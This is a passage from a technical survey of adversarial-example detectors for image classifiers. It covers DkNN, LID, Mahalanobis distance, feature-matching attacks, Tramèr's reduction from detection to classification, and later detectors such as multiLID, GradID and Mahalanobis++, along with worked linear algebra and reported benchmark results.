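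The network improved not only against the attack that uses its training loss but also against the other two. The ordinary classifier's accuracy under PGD also rose, from 31.7% to 40.4% on CIFAR-10. Running the ASK attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered DkNN's accuracy at the fourth block by less than one percentage point. However, attacks still succeeded on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images.

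### What the extra layers bought

On MNIST, an attacker needed a 26% larger $L_2$ change to fool DkNN, which used four layers, than to fool the bare network, and a 16% larger change than to fool a neighbor search at one layer. The 16% figure is only a rough guide to the value of extra layers, because the one-layer version used 5 neighbors and DkNN used 75 per layer. Under AdvKNN's version of BIM, DkNN's accuracy was about five percentage points higher than that of a one-layer search on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only one point higher on SVHN.

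ASK tests this more cleanly on CIFAR-10, because it varies the number of blocks but keeps the network and $K$ fixed. Accuracy under attack was 36.7% with the fourth block alone and 40.1% with all five blocks. At $K = 10$, the gain was only 2.1 points. On Imagenette, checking the third and fourth blocks together was no better than checking the third alone. Extra layers make attacks slightly harder, but adversarial training helped far more in Sitawarin and Wagner's comparison of the two.

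The benefit of the credibility score is much less certain on photographs, because the ASK experiments measure only whether DkNN's label is correct. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* comes closest to providing the missing evidence. Its adaptive attack counts every training image as a neighbor, with a weight that decreases smoothly with distance, and shifts the total weight from the correct class to another. As a detector on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, DkNN did well in some of the paper's tests and failed in others. A newer result on CIFAR-10 is discouraging for neighbor searches in general, since a detector based on cosine distances to neighbors never flagged Borji's unrecognizable images, even when the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

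None of these studies includes an adaptive attack on DkNN with the traffic signs from its original tests or with all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Sitawarin and Wagner did attack a related defense, built by Dubey and colleagues for ImageNet, that averages the network's outputs for an image's nearest neighbors. On MNIST, fooling this defense took a mean change of only 1.26, compared with 1.40 for the undefended network. They tested it only on MNIST and declined to conclude that it would fail on ImageNet.

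## Why clean representation statistics can be imitated

Before the three detectors appeared in 2018, there was evidence that an attacker can control an image's hidden representation. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) took pairs of unrelated images and altered one, the source, until its representation resembled that of the other, the guide. Papernot and McDaniel later tried this technique, called feature matching, on DkNN's first layer.

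If $x$ is the source, $g$ the guide and $f_\ell$ the representation at layer $\ell$, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \|f_\ell(x')-f_\ell(g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The objective contains no label. Sabour and colleagues usually set $\epsilon$ to 10 brightness steps out of 255, slightly more than the typical CIFAR budget, and saw little or no trace of the guide in the altered pictures.

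Most of the tests used Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier whose penultimate layer, FC7, has 4,096 units. At the 10-step limit, the attack removed an average of 88% of the FC7 distance between source and guide. In 100 random pairs, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never gave it the source's. Five other networks, including GoogLeNet, gave the guide's label 97% to 100% of the time.

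The altered images also usually had the same nearest neighbors as their guides. On Caffenet, all three nearest neighbors matched in 71% of pairs, and at least two matched in 95%. On the other networks, all three matched in 72% to 91% of pairs. Sabour and colleagues then ranked each image within its class by its average distance to its three nearest neighbors, which measures how isolated it is. On Caffenet, the altered image and its guide typically differed by about 6 percentage points in this ranking, although the largest difference was 65.

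The neighbor lists excluded the guide image itself because the altered image was so close to it. A defender who has the guide might notice this suspiciously close match. But guides from outside the training set gave the same results, so an attacker can use a photograph that the defender has never seen.

LID, Mahalanobis distance and the neighbors' labels are all functions of the representation. If the altered image's representation exactly matches the guide's at layer $\ell$, it also matches at every later layer, since each layer computes its output from the one before. Any statistic computed from those layers, including these three, then has the same value for both images. A detector that reads only those layers can't reject the altered image without also rejecting the guide, which is a clean photograph. If the match is approximate, a score that varies smoothly with the representation is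 close to the guide's score.

Attacks that target only the label don't produce such a close match. Sabour and colleagues found that images from an earlier attack of this kind were not close to their nearest neighbors and were a poor fit for a Gaussian model of the clean data there. Those images also shared 39% of active FC7 units with the source, compared with 12% for feature matching. The 2018 detectors exploited oddities like these.

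Attacks designed only to change the label can still partly imitate clean representation statistics. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the great majority of adversarial images had representations close to those of real images from the target class. When Carlini and Wagner scored CIFAR images by kernel density at the last hidden layer, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the originals, although the attack was not designed to affect density.

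Sabour and colleagues' results are weakest on the kind of images most detector studies use. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, feature matching worked for some images, but for others they had to raise the perturbation limit until traces of the guide image became visible. Matching also often failed at FC7 when Caffenet had been fine-tuned on a dataset of photographic styles. Evading a detector is easier, though, because the attacker doesn't have to reproduce any particular representation.

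Vision transformers, a newer architecture, have the same weakness. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) made changes to images that were too small to notice but gave them representations matching those of unrelated images. They report in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* that this worked on every image they tried.

### The smallest change that produces a wanted shift

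Linear algebra explains much of this. Near an image $x$, a small change $\delta$ to the pixels moves the representation by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives from the Mahalanobis attack, with one row per unit and one column per pixel value. If the attacker wants to shift the representation by $\Delta$, the change with the smallest $L_2$ size that does so is

$$\delta = J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1}\Delta.$$

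Any candidate $\delta$ is the sum of a combination of the rows of $J$ and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder makes the change larger without affecting the representation, so the best $\delta$ has no remainder and equals $J^\top a$ for some vector $a$. Substituting this into $J\delta = \Delta$ gives $a = (JJ^\top)^{-1}\Delta$.

Take an image with three pixel values and a representation with two units, where

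$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $JJ^\top$ is 25 times the identity matrix, so $a = (0.04, -0.02)$ and $\delta = (0.12, 0.16, -0.1)$. This $\delta$ produces the required shift, since $3(0.12) + 4(0.16) = 1$ and $5(-0.1) = -0.5$. The shift has length 1.118, and the pixel change is a fifth as long, at 0.224. The attacker can also add any multiple of $(4, -3, 0)$ to the pixels without moving the representation.

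The factor of five comes from $J$, which stretches both of these directions by five. In general, $J$ stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Shifting the representation by length 1 along a direction with singular value $\sigma$ requires a pixel change of length $1/\sigma$. If the 5 in the example were 0.1, the third pixel would have to change by −5, which is impossible when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. An attacker can therefore imitate a representation with a small pixel change only if the network is sensitive in the directions in which the representation has to move.

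### Counting constraints

A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and the penultimate layer of the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used has 512 units. An attacker who sets all 512 units to chosen values has to satisfy 512 equations in 3,072 unknowns, which leaves at least 2,560 directions in which the attacker can still change the image.

A detector checks far less than that. The Mahalanobis detector computes one distance per layer, so at the penultimate layer a 511-dimensional surface of representations gets the same score. The LID detector for CIFAR-10 used 26 scores, and the predicted class depends on nine differences between logits. An attacker who fixed all 35 of these numbers would still have at least 3,037 free directions in which to change the image. In practice the requirement is even looser, because the detector adds its scores into one number and only compares that number with a threshold.

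The Mahalanobis detector averages each channel over its spatial grid, which also helps the attacker. Raising one value in a grid and lowering another by the same amount leaves the average unchanged, so the attacker has to control far fewer numbers than if the detector tested the full layer.

Counting free directions doesn't tell us how large a change the attacker needs. Suppose the image is already misclassified, and the attacker wants to extend the wrong class's lead without changing a detector's score. The lead and the score each have a gradient with respect to the pixels. If the two gradients are at right angles, holding the score fixed costs nothing. If the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho$, the required change is longer by a factor of

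$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

That is 15% longer for a cosine of 0.5, 2.3 times as long for 0.9, and seven times as long for 0.99. A single score therefore offers much protection only if almost everything that affects the label also affects the score.

With several scores, $\rho^2$ becomes the share of the squared length of the lead's gradient that combinations of the score gradients can reproduce. If the 26 gradients of the LID scores pointed in random directions, $\rho^2$ would be about 26/3,072, or less than 1%, and the attacker's change would grow by only 0.4%. In practice, the score gradients and the lead's gradient all pass through the same network, so they probably overlap much more, but the overlap would have to be almost complete to stop an attacker.

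An attacker who kept all 512 penultimate features at their original values could not change the label, because the classifier computes the label from those features alone. To imitate clean statistics, the attacker must therefore move the image to a representation that is normal for another class. The image may pass through a region where the detection score is high on the way, and attackers often change the label first and lower the score afterward.

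### Why a whole early layer is hard to match

Counting equations and unknowns gives the opposite result for the first layer of DkNN's MNIST network, which turns 784 pixels into 12,544 numbers. Matching a chosen representation there means solving 12,544 equations with 784 unknowns. Usually no solution exists, because changing the pixels can only move the representation within a surface of at most 784 dimensions. The formula for $\delta$ can't be used either, because $JJ^\top$ has no inverse.

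Early layers also preserve most of the image. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites findings that these layers are largely invertible, so one can approximately recover an image from its early representation. An attacker who closely matches the guide image's early representation has therefore nearly copied its pixels, which is why the first-layer attack on DkNN needed such visible changes.

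The Caffenet experiments show how much the attack's result depends on the layer. The table gives the average share of the original distance to the guide that remained after the attack, for three limits on the change to each pixel value. Caffenet's input has 154,587 values.

| Layer | Numbers in the layer | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 186,624 | 79% | 66% | 45% |
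| Normalization after it | 43,264 | 80% | 66% | 45% |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 32% | 12% | 5% |

The first and last rows fit what counting constraints predicts, but the middle row doesn't. The normalization layer was no easier to match than the larger layer before it, even though it has fewer than a third as many numbers as the input, so that an exact match might seem possible by counting alone. Sabour and colleagues also conclude that the link between dimension and the distance achieved is not straightforward. Small singular values may be the reason, since they mean that some shifts in the representation require a large change to the input even when they are possible in principle.

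Training has surprisingly little effect on how easy feature matching is, so the ease may come partly from the architecture. At the 10-step limit, an untrained Caffenet whose random weight matrices had perpendicular rows also ended with 12% of the FC7 distance remaining, and one with ordinary random weights ended with 26%.

Early layers can still contribute to a detector like DkNN, but the later attacks on it succeeded without closely matching any stored image there.

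### Where the linear picture stops

The formula for $\delta$ is local because it uses the derivatives at one image, and it ignores the limits on pixel values. A black pixel can't get darker, and an $L_\infty$ budget may exclude a solution with a small $L_2$ norm. A unit that is switched off at $x$ has a derivative of zero, so a small change to the image won't switch it on, although a larger one might.

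Curvature matters too. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and optimized that under the same pixel limits. The resulting images removed at most about 20% of the FC7 distance, whereas the ordinary attack removed 88% with a limit of 10 steps. A single linear approximation therefore doesn't describe the network well along the whole path an attack takes. Gradient attacks avoid this problem by taking small steps and recomputing the derivatives at each one.

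### Why the label and the score move together

A defender might hope that the network is sensitive only in the few directions that decide the label. An attacker could then flip the label with a small change to the input but would need a large one to repair the detector's score. This is mathematically possible. The gradient of the wrong class's lead is $J^\top(w_t - w_y)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the penultimate-layer features $z$ with respect to the input, and $w_t$ and $w_y$ are the classifier's weights for the wrong and correct classes. The gradient of a penultimate-layer score $s$ is $J^\top \nabla_z s$. Both gradients contain $J^\top$, but it could stretch $w_t - w_y$ a lot and $\nabla_z s$ hardly at all.

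The detectors' results are evidence against this hope. They catch ordinary attacks because changing pixels by a few brightness steps to alter the label also pushes the score from normal to abnormal. To a first approximation, a score that rises when pixel values change in one direction falls by the same amount when they change in the opposite direction. An attack aimed at the score should therefore be able to lower it with changes of similar size. The Mahalanobis detector's nudge relies on the same effect. A score that hardly responded to small changes would be difficult to manipulate, but it would also miss most small attacks.

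High-confidence examples show that an attacker may not need to target the score, because pushing an image far enough into the wrong class was enough to give it a normal LID. Keeping the detector's exact statistics secret does not help much either, as Borji's held-out detector showed. For an attacker who does want to aim for a particular point, *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a version of feature matching that can target any vector, such as a class mean, instead of the representation of a real image.

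### What robust features would change

The obvious remedy is a network whose representations change little when the pixels change little. Adversarial training encourages this property. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested its effect on feature matching. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with and without adversarial training and tried to match penultimate-layer representations.

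On the ordinary networks, the altered image came close to the target's representation while still looking like the source. On the adversarially trained networks, it stayed far from the target's representation until the allowed $L_2$ change was much larger than the changes used in training. When Engstrom and colleagues removed the limit, the altered image came to resemble the target, so the attack had to change what the image showed. The same happened with targets from classes absent from the training data, which suggests that the effect isn't confined to small neighborhoods of the training images.

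A statistic computed on such features would be harder to imitate. But the label would also be harder to flip, so there would be fewer adversarial examples for the detector to catch. A good detection result might therefore be due more to the adversarial training than to the statistic.

Today's robust networks are also far from the ideal. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed that threshold. They then measured how many dimensions the sampled images filled, using the participation ratio $(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2 / \sum_j \lambda_j^2$, where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network,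 each class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled about 10.

The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the method, because uniform noise already has the same variance in every direction. But the result does show that a small change to almost any noise image can make an ordinary network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions tended to be more accurate under attack, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted, but even the most robust networks had class regions of far higher dimension than natural images. Salvatore and colleagues measured only the classifier's confidence and did not test a detector. Still, if a class region extends in nearly every direction, a few extra scores would have to be unusually well chosen to exclude everything that isn't a real photograph.

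### A good detector is a hidden classifier

A theorem in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that rejecting an adversarial example is harder than it seems, and closer in difficulty to labeling it correctly.

Call a detector robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. The theorem says that anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and labels $x$ correctly under every change up to $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

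1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ and the detector is robust on $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is bound to find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality,

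$$d(x, x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $x'$ is also within the range where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The classifier can therefore fail only on images where the detector isn't robust. Its error rate under attacks up to $\epsilon/2$ is at most the detector's under attacks up to $\epsilon$, and its error rate on clean images is no higher than the detector's either.

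Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The classifier can be written down explicitly, but it is far too slow to use because, for a neural network, the search in step 2 requires solving a hard optimization problem over a region with thousands of dimensions.

A similar construction works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input within $\epsilon/2$ of an input it labels differently. This lowers clean accuracy somewhat, because the detector also rejects clean images that lie too close to a decision boundary.

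### What the published results implied

Readers can use the theorem to check a detection paper. If a detector handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8/255, there must be a slow classifier that gets 90% right at 4/255. The best classifiers of the time, trained without extra data, got about 79% right at 4/255. So either the detection result is wrong, or it implies an unnoticed breakthrough in classification.

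Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the error on clean images, and subtracted the total from 100%. This can count the same image twice, so it tends to understate the claimed performance. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more accurate than the best one known.

At least four of the 14 detectors score hidden representations, and all four are among those 12. They are the kernel density detector, which uses the last hidden layer; the LID and Mahalanobis detectors; and NIC, which checks whether activations follow the patterns seen on clean data. DkNN is not on the list. The last column gives the accuracy of the best classifier at half the detector's limit.

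| Detector | Dataset | Detector's limit | Implied accuracy | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST | $L_2$ of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ of 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet | $L_\infty$ of 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |

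The Mahalanobis row is less certain than the others. Its limit of 20/255 appears to be based on pixels that run from 0 to 1, but Lee and colleagues never stated the scale. If the inputs were normalized, the limit would be only four or five brightness steps, and the implied 81% would no longer stand out, because the best classifiers reached about 85% at 2/255. The attacks by Joe and colleagues, which evaded the Mahalanobis detector almost every time, are much stronger evidence against it.

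Most of the 14 papers did not test adaptive attacks, and Tramèr treated their results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. This is a little harsh on LID, because Ma and colleagues called their detector a proof of concept. The treatment is fairer to papers that did claim security against adaptive attackers. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, for example, reports missing at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST, at a false positive rate of up to 20% and an $L_2$ limit of 8.9. That limit is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace a typical digit with a clean image of a different digit. The attack in the paper therefore can't have been close to the strongest possible.

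Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof of their accuracy, so testing them with weak attacks can't inflate their results. Among these defenses, detectors are about as accurate as classifiers are at half the perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at a limit of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With the limits doubled to 8/255 and 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

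### What the theorem leaves open

A detector result far above those of the best classifiers is a reason for suspicion, but the theorem doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, so someone still has to find the attack. The theorem also doesn't rule out robust detection. People seem to recognize slightly altered pictures without trouble, so robust classifiers presumably can exist, and if they can, so can robust detectors.

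A strong detection result is less suspicious if unlimited computing time would make classifiers more robust, because a slow but very robust classifier built from the detector would then be no surprise. Tramèr argues, without claiming to prove it, that classifiers are more likely limited by a lack of training data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images and falls short only on new ones, and his construction uses no more training data than the detector did.

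The factor of two can also help a defender, because a detector may handle changes twice as large as a classifier of the same accuracy can. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the reverse construction to build a defense. The system rejects inputs close to a decision boundary and trains on the unlabeled test inputs before labeling them. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 73.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier defense the paper cites. This setting is easier than the one the 2018 detectors faced, because the system can learn from the test inputs.

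Tramèr's definition of success counts every rejection of an altered image as correct, even if the change is tiny and harmless. A detector that rejected every image with even slight noise would score well but be useless in practice. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes penalizing rejections by an amount that depends on the size of the change.

The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It therefore covers $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ changes but not adversarial patches, which can alter one region of an image by any amount and which researchers usually measure by the size of that region. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, point out that the reduction doesn't apply in their setting either. In that setting, the attacker may submit any input, both sides have limited computing power,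 and the defender succeeds if it flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

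## Later detectors built on the same measures

Researchers kept building detectors on local dimension, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbors after attacks had defeated the 2018 versions. One use of such a detector is to flag unusual inputs when nobody is targeting it, for example when a user submits the wrong kind of picture. Tests on unusual images measure this reasonably well. The other is to stop an attacker who knows about the detector. Evaluating that use requires adaptive tests, but several of the later papers rely mainly or entirely on oblivious attacks.

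### One number per neighbor

The LID estimator averages the logarithms of $k$ distance ratios, which discards information about how the neighbors are arranged. In the earlier example, neighbors at distances 2, 4, 6 and 8 gave an LID of 1.7. Neighbors at 3.63, 3.63, 3.63 and 8 give the same estimate, although three of them are at the same distance and the fourth is more than twice as far away.

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, left out the averaging. Their detector, multiLID, keeps a separate number for each neighbor:

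$$-\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

The first arrangement gives 1.39, 0.69, 0.29 and 0, and the second gives 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 and 0. Averaging either set and taking the reciprocal gives LID, so multiLID contains all the information in LID. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) applies multiLID to generated images rather than adversarial examples. With ten neighbors, it counts 80 features per image, where LID would give eight. The last number for each layer is always zero, so 72 of the 80 are informative.

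Lorenz and colleagues also argue that reliable detection requires a non-linear classifier applied to these numbers. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that LID's logistic regression performed poorly when trained on several confidence settings at once. A non-linear classifier can learn to flag several different patterns.

Lorenz and colleagues report almost perfect F1 scores on standard attacks against several convolutional networks and datasets. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, so it depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of clean images has an F1 of 0.99 if half the inputs are attacks, but about 0.17 if one input in 1,000 is an attack.

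The extra numbers probably make multiLID better at recognizing attacks like those in its training data. They don't remove the basic weakness, because multiLID is still computed from the representation alone. An altered image that matches a clean guide image's representation at the layers in use has the same multiLID values as the guide. If the near-perfect scores held against every attack, Tramèr's reduction would turn the detector into a near-perfect robust classifier against perturbations half as large.

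### The dimension of gradients

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, measure the intrinsic dimension of gradients instead of representations. For each image, they compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to its final-layer weights. They expect adversarial images to lie in narrow, steep regions of the loss, which should confine their gradients to fewer directions. Adversarial gradients should therefore have a lower intrinsic dimension than clean ones, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues expected for representations.

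To test a single image, GradID adds the image's gradient to a reference set of gradients from clean images and estimates the dimension of the enlarged set. It flags the image if the estimate falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for clean images. On CIFAR-10, it detected 92.7% of DeepFool images, 96.4% of FGSM images and 100% of PGD and Carlini-Wagner images. Detection rates on COCO, a set of larger everyday photographs, ranged from 85.4% to 95.3%.

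Those thresholds are also set to flag about 20% of clean images. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, that means about 200 false alarms for every attack caught. Razmjoo and colleagues compare these detection rates with those of other detectors, but not with those of LID or Mahalanobis distance.

The published algorithm has a more serious problem, which is that it takes the image's label as an input. The paper defines the loss using the true label, and a deployed detector wouldn't have that. To see why it matters, let $z$ be the penultimate representation, $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient with respect to the final weight matrix $W$ is

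$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,z^\top.$$

When the network is confidently right, $p$ is almost equal to $e_y$ and the gradient nearly vanishes. When it is confidently wrong, $p - e_y$ has an entry near −1 for the true class and one near +1 for the wrong class. The true label alone therefore makes misclassified images stand out, whether or not they were attacked. A defender who knew the true label could compare it with the prediction instead of estimating a dimension. If the gradient were computed with the predicted label, it would be about as small for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer.

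The CIFAR-10 results are therefore hard to interpret as evidence about intrinsic dimension. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused mainly on non-adaptive attacks and leave stronger tests to future work.

### Mahalanobis distances that fit the data better

The clearest progress has been in detecting out-of-distribution inputs. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the length of the representation vector largely explains why the Mahalanobis distance works very well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others of similar accuracy.

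If each class followed a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the lengths of its representations would cluster tightly around

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all directions. In the networks where the detector did badly, lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. Inputs with short representations got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ordinary or not. When Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the representations of unusual images, detection improved, and when they shortened them, it got worse.

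This explains why the detector can fail on very simple images. A plain black picture produces little activity in the network, so its representation is short and the detector accepts it. On one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the detector failed 14 of 17 tests with noise and other artificial images.

To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every representation by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. They tested this on 44 ImageNet networks with five sets of unusual images. The table gives the percentage of unusual images that each detector wrongly accepted when its threshold flagged 5% of ordinary ones, so lower is better. The last two columns use the relative Mahalanobis distance.

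| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalized | Relative | Relative, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| SwinV2-B, a vision transformer | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
| ViT-B16 with heavily regularized training | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| ResNet50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |

Normalizing improved detection with the ordinary distance on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were transformers whose representations already had about the lengths that the Gaussian model predicts, which supports the explanation. The normalized detector also passed all 17 tests with artificial images on CLIP. But it still accepts about a third of unusual images on average, so it is a better but far from complete filter for unattended use.

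These tests involve no attacker, and the change should not make attacks harder. Dividing by the length is a smooth operation, so an attacker can still compute gradients through it. The attacker can also now change the representation's length without affecting the score. Fort's attack had already worked against the relative distance.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, changed how the defender estimates the covariance. Their method looks for the most compact subset of the clean representations, the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and estimates the Gaussian from that subset alone. A second version discards individual entries of a representation instead of whole images. Each class $k$ gets its own covariance matrix,

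$$\Sigma^{(k)} = \Theta \odot \Gamma^{(k)},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix $\Theta$ holds the structure that all classes share, and $\Gamma^{(k)}$ holds what is specific to one class. This relaxes the assumption of a tied covariance that Lee and colleagues made.

The same framework also covers machine-written text, false statements and watermarks. For adversarial images, Zhang and colleagues found that it matched or beat LID and the original Mahalanobis detector in easier cases, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the original Mahalanobis detector against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on CIFAR-100. They suggest that estimating so many covariances together is unstable in high dimensions. The random projection they first use to compress the representations may also be a reason, because it mixes low-variance directions with the rest, and Kamoi and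 Kobayashi had found that detection depends on those directions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their estimates stay bounded even if nearly half of the clean sample in each class is corrupted, which protects against bad training data. The theorem doesn't apply to adversarial examples, because they arrive after the defender has fitted the detector. None of the attacks in the image tests targeted the detector.

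### Comparing neighbors with influential training images

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2020) built a detector that finds an input's nearest training images, as DkNN does, but compares them with the training images that most influenced the prediction. An influence function finds the influential images by estimating how the network's loss on the input would change if a given training image had counted for slightly more or less in training. The idea, as *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes it, is that the nearest and the most influential images should correspond for a clean input but not for an adversarial one.

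This uses information that the earlier detectors ignore. Influence depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and for weights in early layers that gradient depends on early activations. An attacker who copies a clean image's penultimate representation doesn't automatically copy its early activations. Imitating both sets of training images might therefore be harder than imitating the neighbors alone, but measuring how much harder would require an adaptive attack.

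Wang, Li and colleagues describe existing detectors, including this one, as less effective against even some oblivious attacks, namely DeepFool and the elastic-net attack. They report that their own detector consistently outperformed the influence detector, LID, DkNN and the Mahalanobis detector on recent attacks. Their detector replaces hand-designed statistics with a small trained network that processes the hidden layers as a sequence, much as a text classifier processes the words of a sentence. They also cite a finding by Cohen and colleagues that DkNN detects best when it uses only the penultimate layer. If that holds generally, it undercuts DkNN's premise that checking every layer helps.

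They argue that an attacker typically has no access to the detector, because its outputs are usually hidden. That may be realistic for some systems, but secrecy did little to protect the 2018 detectors from high-confidence and transferred examples.

### Nearest neighbors on retrained representations

A defense can also keep the neighbor search and change the network that produces the representations. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the network's final classifier with a vote among the 75 nearest training images at one hidden layer. The system never rejects an input, so it succeeds only if its label is hard to change.

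They trained networks in several ways, including as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without labels. They attacked the vote with a simplified version of their 2019 gradient attack on DkNN. The table gives the average $L_2$ change needed to alter the predicted label. For comparison, it also gives the change needed by the Carlini-Wagner attack when the same network classifies the input itself.

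| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy with neighbors | Mean change, network alone | Mean change, with neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None (raw pixels) | 94.57% | not applicable | 3.14 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.70% | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| MNIST | Trained to separate the classes | 99.40% | 1.25 | 1.71 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 95.09% | not applicable | 3.07 |
| MNIST | Adversarially trained | 97.26% | 2.91 | 3.04 |
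| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.01% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 79.45% | 1.24 | 2.30 |

On MNIST, the networks whose representations changed least when the pixels changed were mostly the hardest to fool. Sitawarin and Wagner measured this sensitivity by the largest singular value of $J$, the matrix of derivatives that determines how easily an attacker can shift a representation. It averaged 26 for the ordinary network and 38 for the one trained to separate the classes, but only 1.5 for the autoencoder. LID was a poorer guide to robustness, as the autoencoder's representations had the highest LID they measured, 14.5, even though a high LID should in theory make neighbors easier to change.

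Sitawarin and Wagner warned that the adaptive attack probably didn't find the smallest changes. Their 2020 attack showed how much this mattered by removing most of the apparent benefit of a neighbor search at one layer of an ordinary MNIST network.

The last row of the table probably has the same problem. Sitawarin and Wagner report that this system still classified 51.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change them by up to 1.5. In Tramèr's comparison, the best classifiers reached only 36%, even at a smaller limit of 1.35. Beating them by that much would have been a major advance in robust classification, so a weak attack is the likelier explanation. The ASK training method, which directly adapts the network to the neighbor search, later produced much smaller gains under a stronger attack.

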